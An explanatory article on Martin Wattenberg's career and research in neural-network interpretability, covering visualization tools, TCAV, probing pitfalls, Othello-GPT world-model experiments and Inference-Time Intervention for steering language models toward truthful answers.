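# Martin Wattenberg on world models inside language models and tools for interpreting them

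## Wattenberg's career and his tools for looking inside neural networks

Martin Wattenberg is an American computer scientist and artist who works on data visualization and the interpretation of neural networks, the layered systems of arithmetic behind today's image classifiers and chatbots. A neural network's behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers, rather than hand-written rules, which a training procedure adjusts until the network produces the right outputs. Anyone with access can read every number and still not know why the network classifies one photograph as a zebra and another as a horse. Interpretability is the field that works on this problem.

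Wattenberg came to the study of neural networks through data visualization. He and Fernanda Viégas, his collaborator for two decades, spent years building displays that let people spot things they would never have found in a table. From the mid-2010s, they increasingly visualized data from inside neural networks. He has recently studied whether a language model, which learns only to continue text, forms an internal model of what the text is about, and whether users should get to see that model.

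Wattenberg earned a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley in 1996. He then went to Dow Jones, where he directed research and development at the investing site SmartMoney.com. His Map of the Market (1998) showed the price changes of hundreds of companies as rectangles on one screen. It was the first "treemap" on the web and was widely copied. In 2002 he moved to IBM, where he founded the Visual Communication Lab and led it with Viégas. Their history flow visualizations showed the edits to a Wikipedia article as colored bands and led to the first scientific study of how Wikipedia's editors repair vandalism. Many Eyes (2007) was a public website where anyone could upload and chart data. The two left IBM in 2010 to start Flowing Media, a visualization studio, and four months later joined Google to lead a visualization group in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

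At Google they made charts for Search, YouTube and Google Analytics before turning mainly to machine learning. In 2017 they founded PAIR (People + AI Research), a Google initiative on how people understand and work with AI systems. Wattenberg joined Harvard in 2021. His faculty page at Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, lists him as Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science. He and Viégas lead the Insight + Interaction Lab there, and he still works part-time in PAIR, which is now part of Google DeepMind. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he currently aims to make AI "broadly accessible and reflective of human values".

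Wattenberg's co-author Been Kim led the work on concept directions at Google. Kenneth Li, a co-author at Harvard, is first author of the Othello-GPT experiments, in which a small network learned a board game from lists of moves, and of Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making a model answer more truthfully. Another co-author, Yida Chen, led TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows what a chatbot infers about its user. Neel Nanda and Andrew Lee worked with Wattenberg on a follow-up study of Othello-GPT.

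### Two neurons, four photographs

A toy network is enough to introduce the vocabulary. When a photograph enters an image network, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. These intermediate numbers are the *activations*. A layer with two neurons produces two of them, so each photograph becomes a point on a sheet of paper. (Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and nobody can draw the space, but the arithmetic is the same.)

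Suppose two photographs of striped things produce the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two random photographs produce (0, 1) and (2, 1). The striped pair averages (4, 5) and the random pair (1, 1). The arrow from the random average to the striped one is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. That arrow is a *concept direction* for "striped", meaning a direction in the space of activations along which the concept varies. Subtracting one average from the other is one of several ways to find such a direction.

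A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of them, here 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The sum is 5.8 and 7.0 for the striped photographs and 0.8 and 2.0 for the random ones, so a probe that classifies anything above 3.9 as "striped" gets all four right.

An *intervention* changes the activations while the network runs, to see whether the output changes as predicted. Take the random photograph at (2, 1) and move it five units along the concept direction, to (5, 5). What happens to the network's "zebra" score depends on the layers above:

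- If they compute twice the first activation minus the second, the score rises from 3 to 5.
- If they compute four times the first minus three times the second, the score is 5 before and 5 after.

The probe is equally accurate in both cases, yet a network with the four-and-three formula makes no use of stripes when it scores zebras. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, put the distinction as two questions: does the network encode the concept, and does it use the concept for its prediction? A probe can answer only the question about encoding. Much of the argument over Wattenberg's later work turns on this gap. (When the aim is to alter behavior and not to test a hypothesis, researchers call the same operation *steering*.)

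### Tools for looking

The tools that Wattenberg helped to build at Google and Harvard differ mainly in what they put in front of a person's eyes.

Some of these tools show how a network trains or how it is structured. TensorFlow Playground runs a tiny network in a web page. The visitor picks a pattern of colored dots, adds or removes neurons, and watches the boundary between the colors take shape. The TensorBoard graph visualizer works with full-sized models, whose diagrams can contain thousands of operations. It groups the operations into nested boxes that an engineer opens one at a time. GAN Lab, which Minsuk Kahng led, animates two competing networks, one producing fake data and the other trying to tell it from real data. It runs on TensorFlow.js, a library for training and running networks in a browser. Daniel Smilkov, Nikhil Thorat and others at Google developed the library from their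 earlier deeplearn.js.

Other tools show data and a model's behavior rather than the network's internals. Facets displays a whole training set so that users can spot gaps and unbalanced categories. The What-If Tool lets a user edit one record, for example by changing a loan applicant's income, and see whether the prediction changes. "Attacking Discrimination with Smarter Machine Learning", an interactive article written with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, lets readers set the credit-score cutoffs for two groups of borrowers and see that different definitions of fairness require different cutoffs.

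The tools closest to Wattenberg's later questions show representations, meaning a network's activations. The Embedding Projector plots high-dimensional vectors as a cloud of points that a user can rotate and search. The "interlingua" pictures came from a Google system that translated among many languages with a single network. Sentences with the same meaning in English, Japanese and Korean sit close together in these pictures, a hint that the network had a partly shared code for meaning.

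"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" (2019) studied BERT, a widely used language model Google released in 2018. Andy Coenen, Emily Reif and their co-authors found that BERT's vectors for a word form separate clusters for its different senses. They also gave a mathematical reason why distances between word vectors can mirror the grammatical tree of a sentence. AttentionViz (2023), by Catherine Yeh and others at the Harvard lab, visualizes attention heads. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, use these parallel units to move information between positions in a text. Each head matches "query" vectors against "key" vectors, and AttentionViz plots both kinds from many sentences in one space.

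These displays are useful for forming hypotheses, but they don't test them. Seeing a cluster, for example, doesn't show whether the network uses it.

### TCAV: from a picture to a number

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2018. TCAV tests whether a concept people understand matters to a network's output, such as whether stripes matter to its recognition of zebras, and gives the result as a number between 0 and 1. The network does not need retraining, and "striped" does not have to be one of the categories it learned.

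The user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, a flat surface in activation space, and points toward the striped side.

Next comes a photograph *x* of a zebra. Write *f*(*x*) for its activations at the chosen layer and *h* for the function by which the remaining layers turn activations into a zebra score. The sensitivity of that score to stripes is the directional derivative

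S(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*,

the rate at which the score changes as the activations move a tiny distance along *v*. In the toy network the two-minus-one formula has gradient (2, −1), so the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The four-and-three formula gives exactly 0. In a real network the gradient differs from photograph to photograph, so TCAV repeats the calculation for every zebra picture and reports the share with S(*x*) above zero. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8.

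TCAV can give evidence about whether a model uses a feature, which a probe cannot, because the directional derivative amounts to a very small intervention. But it doesn't measure the effect of larger changes, so a feature can matter a great deal overall and still have a derivative near zero once the score has flattened out.

Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. So Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures, and run a t-test on the scores. A meaningful concept should give consistent scores that differ from 0.5, the value expected of a direction unrelated to the class. At one layer of GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always ranked first.

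TCAV confirmed expected links in two widely used classifiers (red with fire engines, stripes with zebras) and also found less welcome ones. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", though nobody had trained the network on gender. The team also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network relied on the signs doctors use for grade 4, but for grade 1 it gave weight to aneurysms typical of a higher grade, which fits its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

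The best evidence in the paper comes from an experiment with a known answer. The team trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each image. Depending on the training set, the word was always, sometimes or never a reliable label. Then they removed the captions, which should reduce accuracy only in networks that had relied on the word. TCAV's scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched the results. The experiment covered only three classes and four networks, but researchers seldom test interpretability methods against a known answer.

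TCAV became one of the most influential methods of its kind. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) describe its extensions to video and to explanations of single images, and note that researchers now also add concept vectors to a model's activations to steer it. They also show that the TCAV score can be unstable. One run may give 0.7 and the next 0.5 only because the random pictures changed. As the number *N* of random examples grows, the variance of the vector shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, but the variance of the score does not necessarily shrink.

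The problem comes from counting the signs of the sensitivities. When a concept hardly matters, its sensitivities are close to zero, and a tiny change in the vector turns positive values negative. Schnoor and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

Even a steadier score would not establish what the vector stands for. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected pictures that wrongly triggered a "building" vector, apparently because of the sky in them. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the general problem that a concept's score includes the contribution of any concepts that occur with it. The test against random pictures does not detect this problem, because the sky appears with the buildings in all 500 runs.

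### When the picture misleads

Wattenberg's group has put unusual effort into showing how its own kind of picture goes wrong. Many plots of representations depend on t-SNE, a technique from 2008 that flattens high-dimensional points onto a page while trying to keep neighbors together. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, fed it toy data whose structure they already knew:

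- Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, came out about the same size. The algorithm expands dense regions and contracts sparse ones, so cluster sizes carry no information.
- With three clusters, one pair five times as far apart as another, the distances often came out equal. One setting of "perplexity", roughly a guess at how many close neighbors each point has, got them right for clusters of 50 points. For clusters of 200 points, none of the settings they tried did.
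- Five hundred points of pure noise, at low perplexity, formed what looked like dramatic clusters.

By these standards, readers can reasonably trust the interlingua pictures when they show translations of a sentence close together, but the distances between groups of sentences mean little.

The warning seems to have had limited effect. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that 75 used t-SNE, often to judge distances or densities that it does not preserve. The pattern held among papers published after the 2016 article. Their interviews suggested that practitioners had little motivation to read such guidance, and they somewhat reluctantly propose letting software choose the technique.

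Saliency maps raise a different difficulty. Such a map colors each pixel of an image by how much a tiny change in it would alter the class score. The maps tend to look like static with a faint object inside. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, a paper with Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg among its authors, conjectured that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat, and average:

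M̂(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ M(*x* + noise).

About 50 copies with 10–20% noise produced maps that looked cleaner and lined up better with the object. This was a visual judgment. The paper states that there was no ground truth to score the maps against, and that the static might accurately reflect what the network does. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still used SmoothGrad, with about 50 samples, and described the nature of the noise as uncertain.

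Within months, the TCAV paper gave a partial answer about usefulness. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps from the caption experiment, some made with SmoothGrad and some with a rival method, and asked how much the picture and the caption had mattered to the network. People ranked the two correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This was one artificial task, but it is evidence against assuming that a cleaner map is more informative.

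*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), with Viégas and Wattenberg as senior authors, described a subtler failure in a common method for interpreting neurons in language models. The method is to find the sentences that activate a neuron most and look for what they share. For neuron 221 in BERT's final layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date and recounted an event. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Using only one of these datasets would have produced a tidy but wrong account of the neuron.

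Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in activation space, and 14% of lists of randomly drawn sentences. A striking list of examples is therefore no evidence that a direction is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain most of this by geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The sentences farthest along any direction in a region therefore share a theme, which differs from one dataset to another. Annotators' eagerness to find patterns added to the problem.

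They did not rule out concept directions, since some words grew steadily more or less frequent along the same neuron in all four of their datasets. This held for only 1.9% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 23–30% within any single dataset. They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites the illusion as a reason for stricter tests of claims about what neurons encode.

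*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this concern. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity using standard statistics. Similarly, saliency maps, probes and even some intervention-based methods can produce plausible explanations of a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. TCAV's safeguard varies the pictures but keeps the network fixed. The paper proposes also running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network and checking whether the real one does better. Twenty copies are enough for a result at the 5% level.

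Linear probes for positive or negative sentiment, trained on BERT's activations for 1,000 sentences from film reviews, beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. They did not beat probes on 100 randomized BERTs by a statistically significant margin at any layer, though the gap widened in later layers. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the randomized models only in the middle layers. BERT may well compute something about sentiment that this small experiment missed. But much of what a probe finds is already present in the vectors that represent the input words, and it can still be detected after those vectors pass through randomized layers.

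The paper's last example bears on world models. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and took the probes' success as a sign that the model represents geography. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the input vectors for the place names alone account for about 45% of the variation in location, before any layer processes them. Passing them through randomized layers lowers that to about 38%. Trained layers raise it slightly, and by the final layers the lead over the random baseline is statistically clear. The model learns some geography beyond what its input vectors hold, but much less than the probe's raw accuracy would suggest.

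## Othello-GPT and what counts as a world model

Some researchers infer that a language model stores surface statistics, a very long list of correlations between pieces of text, because it learns only to continue text. Others suspect that predicting text well sometimes requires a representation of whatever produced it, and that training can create one. Geography is a poor test of this because the vectors for place names already contain much of the map. A board game is a better one because its rules determine the exact position after every sequence of moves, so researchers can check a network's representation square by square.

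Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times in a game, but the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

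The team, led by Kenneth Li, trained Othello-GPT, an 8-layer GPT (a small transformer), on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input contained only the names of squares, encoded as 60 arbitrary symbols. The input did not describe the board or indicate which squares are adjacent, such as D3 and D4. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorized games, the team trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

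The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a small hidden layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong, against about 26% on the random network. If the nonlinear probes were flexible enough to work out the board by themselves, they should have succeeded on the random network too.

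### Flipping one disc

Li and his co-authors tested whether Othello-GPT uses this board by editing the board while the network was running. For example, the probe might read square E6 as white when the researchers want the network to continue as if the square were black.

1. They run the network on the game so far, stop partway through its layers, and take the activations *x* at the latest move.
2. They write down a target board, identical except that E6 is black, and measure the probe's error *L* against it. They keep the probe fixed and change the activations instead, by *x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, in small steps until the probe reads E6 as black.
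3. They run the next layer. It partly restores the white disc, because it also draws on activations from earlier moves, which nobody has edited. So they repeat the edit after each layer up to the last.
4. They compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

The team takes the network's top *N* predictions, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counts the moves wrongly included plus those wrongly left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Over 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The unreachable positions are the stronger test because the network cannot have seen any game that leads to them.

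Li and colleagues also used the edit to make latent saliency maps, which they describe as a generalization of TCAV. They flip the network's internal representation of each square in turn and color the square by how much the probability of the predicted move falls. For the network trained on random games, the highlighted squares are almost exactly those that make the move legal. A second network, trained on championship games, produced more scattered maps, which the team attributed to expert strategy.

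### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes failed, Li and his co-authors called the representation "nonlinear in an essential way". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the failure to the probes' labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides and represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

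If an activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so over a whole game the activation alone doesn't indicate the disc's color. Adding a second activation for whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe, because color depends on the product of the two, which a weighted sum can't compute. A nonlinear probe can learn the product. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probe doesn't need that product, and linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) separately found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the new labels work, even on a one-layer version of the network.

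Editing also became simpler. Adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activations at every layer flips the disc, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erases a disc, with 0.02 errors. The 2022 measurements are still valid, but the representation was much simpler than they suggested.

Reading the board this way takes 192 separate directions, three for each of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for parts that these directions share. Their probe learns one vector **r** for each square, one vector **f** for each of the three states, and a linear map from the activations to a matrix **B**. The score for square *s* being in state *c* is **r**ₛᵀ**B** **f**_c. Using 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe reads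 the board almost perfectly with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. The square vectors lie on a curved surface that keeps the rows and columns in order.

Lee and colleagues could also recover the 192 directions from these parts, and they suggest that directions may be projections of richer structures. The recovery is unsurprising with 64 numbers per square, since a version that size can express essentially any set of linear probes. The reduction from 64 to 52 numbers per square is modest, but it is better evidence of shared structure.

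### A definition that an experiment can test

By this time researchers were using "world model" in several senses. In reinforcement learning, for example, it usually means a system that predicts the results of actions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three such systems on simple control tasks and found that none solved them by modeling the dynamics faithfully.

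Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use a less demanding definition, in which a world model need only represent the current state of whatever produced the input. They split the network's computation into *f*₁, which turns the input into activations, and *f*₂, which turns the activations into the output. Othello-GPT fits this scheme.

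| Part of the definition | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| World *W* | The game in progress |
| Observation α, from *W* to the input *X* | Writing down each move |
| Activations *Z* = *f*₁(*X*) | The numbers at a chosen layer |
| Output *Y* = *f*₂(*Z*) | Scores for the next move |
| World model *M* | Each square as mine, yours or empty |
| Modeling function φ₁, from *W* to *M* | Looking at the board |
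| Reading function *g*, from *Z* to *M* | The linear probe |

The activations contain the world model if *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ₁(*w*), at least approximately, for every state *w* of the world. This means that reading the board from the activations gives the same answer as looking at the board. Both *g* and φ₁ must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise the definition would be trivial, because a complicated enough *g* could compute the board state itself.

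Even so, many trivial cases would meet the definition, so it comes with further conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. Othello-GPT's representation of which squares are occupied fails this condition. Outside the four center squares, a square is occupied exactly when its name appears in the list of moves, and a weighted sum can detect that. Ownership is different, because it depends on every capture since the disc was placed. The poor results on random networks support the view that training created the representation of ownership.

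A world model inside a network is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the network's output. Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets this definition because the network's task is only to predict moves, and different boards can allow the same moves. A network trained to draw the board would have to represent it, so finding that representation would be unsurprising.

To be *causal*, a world model must determine some aspect of the network's output. Formally, *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)), where *h* extracts that aspect. In Othello, *h* extracts the moves that the network treats as legal, and φ₂ represents the rules of the game. The disc-flipping experiments are direct evidence for this, because the network's predictions after an edit match the legal moves on the edited board.

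A *causally complete* world model determines the whole output. Othello-GPT could meet this standard in principle, since the ideal prediction for random games gives every legal move equal probability, and the board determines which moves are legal. In practice it falls short. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder cues may be enough. Edits to 1,000 late positions still left an average of only 0.112 errors, so the board matters at that stage too, and two mechanisms seem to operate in parallel.

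The last term, *local*, describes a world model that works only for some states of the world. The term matters little for a network trained on only one game, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

They also concede that Othello-GPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one that Jennifer Lin and others had found. After a move at A4, if B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a shortcut, because B4 and C4 can hold discs that the move did not capture. Singh and colleagues found that short rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well, and many of these neurons detect that a move has become legal along a particular line.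 Some heuristics help to build the board and others use it, so their existence doesn't refute the world model, though it does make errors more likely in unusual positions.

### Tests of behavior

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and his co-authors studied the question without examining the network's internals. They point out that legal predictions can be weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a valid prediction in more than 99% of positions, because the columns take so long to fill.

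Their tests therefore use longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different states, it should identify the continuations that are allowed after one but not the other (distinction). A transformer trained on shortest taxi routes through Manhattan nearly always made legal turns, and a linear probe could identify its current intersection 91% of the time, but the transformer scored 0.10 out of 1 on compression. When the team replaced about one turn in a hundred with the legal turn that the transformer ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%.

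The Othello-GPT network trained on random games did far better. It scored 0.98 on compression and 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures of distinction, and it kept producing legal games even when the team overrode half its moves. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27, and only 66% of its games were valid when the team replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones. The 2024 tests therefore support the original claim for the network it mainly rests on. They also suggest that the championship network's scattered saliency maps may reflect a poor model of the board as much as a grasp of strategy. That network's training data came from about 140,000 games, less than a hundredth of the random set, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expert play from that of scarce data.

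Othello networks did worse on the next test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small set of labeled games, and looked at how it labeled others. If the network uses the board position, two games that reach the same position should get the same label, and games that reach different positions should often get different ones. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62 on these two measures, while one without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had not helped.

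The networks tended to treat different boards as alike when the same moves were legal on them. Networks trained further to output the board often got squares wrong but still recovered "enough of" the board, in the paper's phrase, to get the legal moves right.

Part of this dispute is over definition. The 2024 paper defines a network as recovering a world if it generates exactly the sequences that the world permits. Wattenberg's criteria concern the network's internals, so perfect accuracy isn't enough to satisfy them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a lookup table that predicts every tic-tac-toe position but can't usefully be called a model of the game. A network can also represent the board and use that representation to choose moves, but fail to draw on it when trained for a new task. The 2025 result is therefore compatible with the disc-flipping experiments.

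But the disagreement is partly about substance. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg themselves write that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to new conditions. The 2025 result counts against Othello networks on that question, and it shows that meeting the internal criteria doesn't guarantee that performance will carry over.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how a board can be readable and fragile at once. Three sources of training signal can teach a network to represent a square at a given move:

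- the prediction of the very next move;
- later predictions, which draw on the activations at this move;
- predictions elsewhere in the game that rely on the same weights.

If a square doesn't affect which moves are legal next, the first source contributes nothing measurable. The other two still contribute, so the network learns the square, but less robustly. Linear probes decoded such squares less accurately than relevant ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The weaker learning fits the finding that networks confuse boards with the same legal moves, and the other two sources explain why probes can recover the irrelevant squares at all.

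Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on pairs of games, some with different rules. In one game, for example, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Each network evidently shared most of its board representation between the two games, since probes trained on one game could be used to edit the other's board almost as well as probes trained on that other game. When two games had the same rules but the names of the squares were scrambled, a single rotation of the activations converted one game's representation into the other's. Where the rules conflict, a mechanism in the middle layers selects which set applies, and the researchers could steer it.

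Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied what Othello-GPT learns about the rules of the game rather than about board positions. The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises through the game, to 7.1% at move 58. (The 0.01% figure counts only its top prediction.) Linear probes can tell legal from illegal moves, and can distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing, and moving out of turn. A detector trained without labels, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. This rose to 75% with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a few active features. The study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the network uses this information.

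### Beyond the board

Wattenberg's group has also looked for world models in networks that make pictures. A latent diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. It is trained on flat images without depth measurements. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Yida Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found that linear probes could recover from such a model's activations how near each part of the scene was, and whether it belonged to the main object or the background. The probes could do this early in the process, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. Changing these representations also changed the resulting image, which is evidence that the model uses them. The emergent condition is harder to judge here than in Othello, because a finished picture contains plenty of clues to depth.

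A language model can form a map within a single prompt, without further training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Wattenberg and colleagues arranged familiar words at random on a grid, so that a word's neighbors were unrelated to its meaning. They then gave a model the list of words visited on a random walk across the grid. After enough steps, the model's activations for the words took on the geometry of the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the effect, but found that models often could not use the new representations flexibly. Vafa and his co-authors found a similar gap when they gave Othello networks new tasks.

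Li, Viégas and Wattenberg prefer to ask questions that experiments can settle: whether a simple probe can read a specified model from the network's activations, whether the input or output already contained that model, and whether editing it changes the output as predicted. They call the question of whether a network "understands" Othello or space "a recipe for (ironically) misunderstandings", though debates over such results easily turn to it.

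## Changing a model's behavior through its activations

The Othello experiments changed activations to test a hypothesis about a game. Wattenberg's group has also changed them to improve what language models write. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, studied LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Linear probes on its activations could tell true answers from false ones with up to 83.3% accuracy, yet only 31.6% of the model's own answers were true. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since random guessing would give a probe 50% accuracy. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is an attempt to get more of the information the probes detected into the model's answers.

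The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, such as what scholars once believed about the shape of the Earth. (They thought it was round.) The method has five steps:

1. Pair each question with its listed true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run every pair through the model and record the output of each attention head at the last token, the last word or piece of a word.
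2. Train a linear probe on each head with four fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest. Many heads do no better than chance.
3. Keep the *K* most accurate heads. Li and colleagues settled on *K* = 48.
4. For each of these heads, subtract the average activations for false answers from the average for true ones. Scaled to length 1, this is the head's truthful direction θ. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the activations along it.
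5. Each time the model generates a token, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head. The strength α was 15.

If *x*ₗ is the vector that enters layer *l*, the attention part of the layer becomes

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + Σₕ *Q*ₕ(Attₕ(*P*ₕ*x*ₗ) + ασₕθₕ).

Here *P*ₕ maps the vector into the head's smaller space, Attₕ brings in information from other positions, and *Q*ₕ maps the result back. For heads outside the chosen 48, θₕ is zero.

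Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, (1, 2), its truthful direction is (0.6, 0.8), and σ is 0.1. With α = 15, the shift is 15 × 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), so the head's output becomes (1.9, 3.2). The shift is the same for every question and every token, so a developer can store it in the model with almost no extra computation.

In the best-known result, ITI raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Alpaca's share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The loss of helpfulness is clearer in Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that its share of informative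 answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger shifts produce more refusals to comment and eventually lower the combined score.

Putting examples in the prompt, a simpler method than ITI, worked better on the original LLaMA-7B. When each method could use 5% of the questions, prompting raised the combined score from 30.5% to 49.5%, while ITI raised it to 43.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions, without retuning, to three other tests in which the model ranks given answers. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects.

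### Does the direction stand for truth?

These experiments show that the direction changes the model's answers, but not whether the model "knows" the truth. Li and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks, but they suggest that training gives a model "a world model of real-world truths". There is a decent argument for their view. A constant vector can't contain facts such as the shape of the Earth, so any correct details in the new answers must come from the model.

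But shifting the activations by a constant amount could also make a model more inclined to contradict a question's premise, which helps on a test built from misconceptions. In Othello-GPT, the researchers could predict which moves each edit would make legal. With ITI, the prediction is only that more answers will be true, which several different changes could cause.

Later work on TruthfulQA makes this alternative harder to dismiss. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a response from the benchmark's creators, introduced a two-choice version in which the wrong answers are closer to the right ones in length and format. It added that the creators' own checks in 2021 and 2022 had not found models exploiting such cues much. *Judging by the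 Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) separated true from false answers fairly well using six surface features, and released a cleaned dataset. For example, according to its project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

ITI's main scores are for answers that the model wrote itself, so a multiple-choice shortcut doesn't invalidate them. The probes are more vulnerable because they were trained on TruthfulQA's own answers. Their accuracy and the truthful directions may partly reflect how those answers are phrased. The gains on the three other tests are therefore better evidence of a general effect than the larger gain on TruthfulQA.

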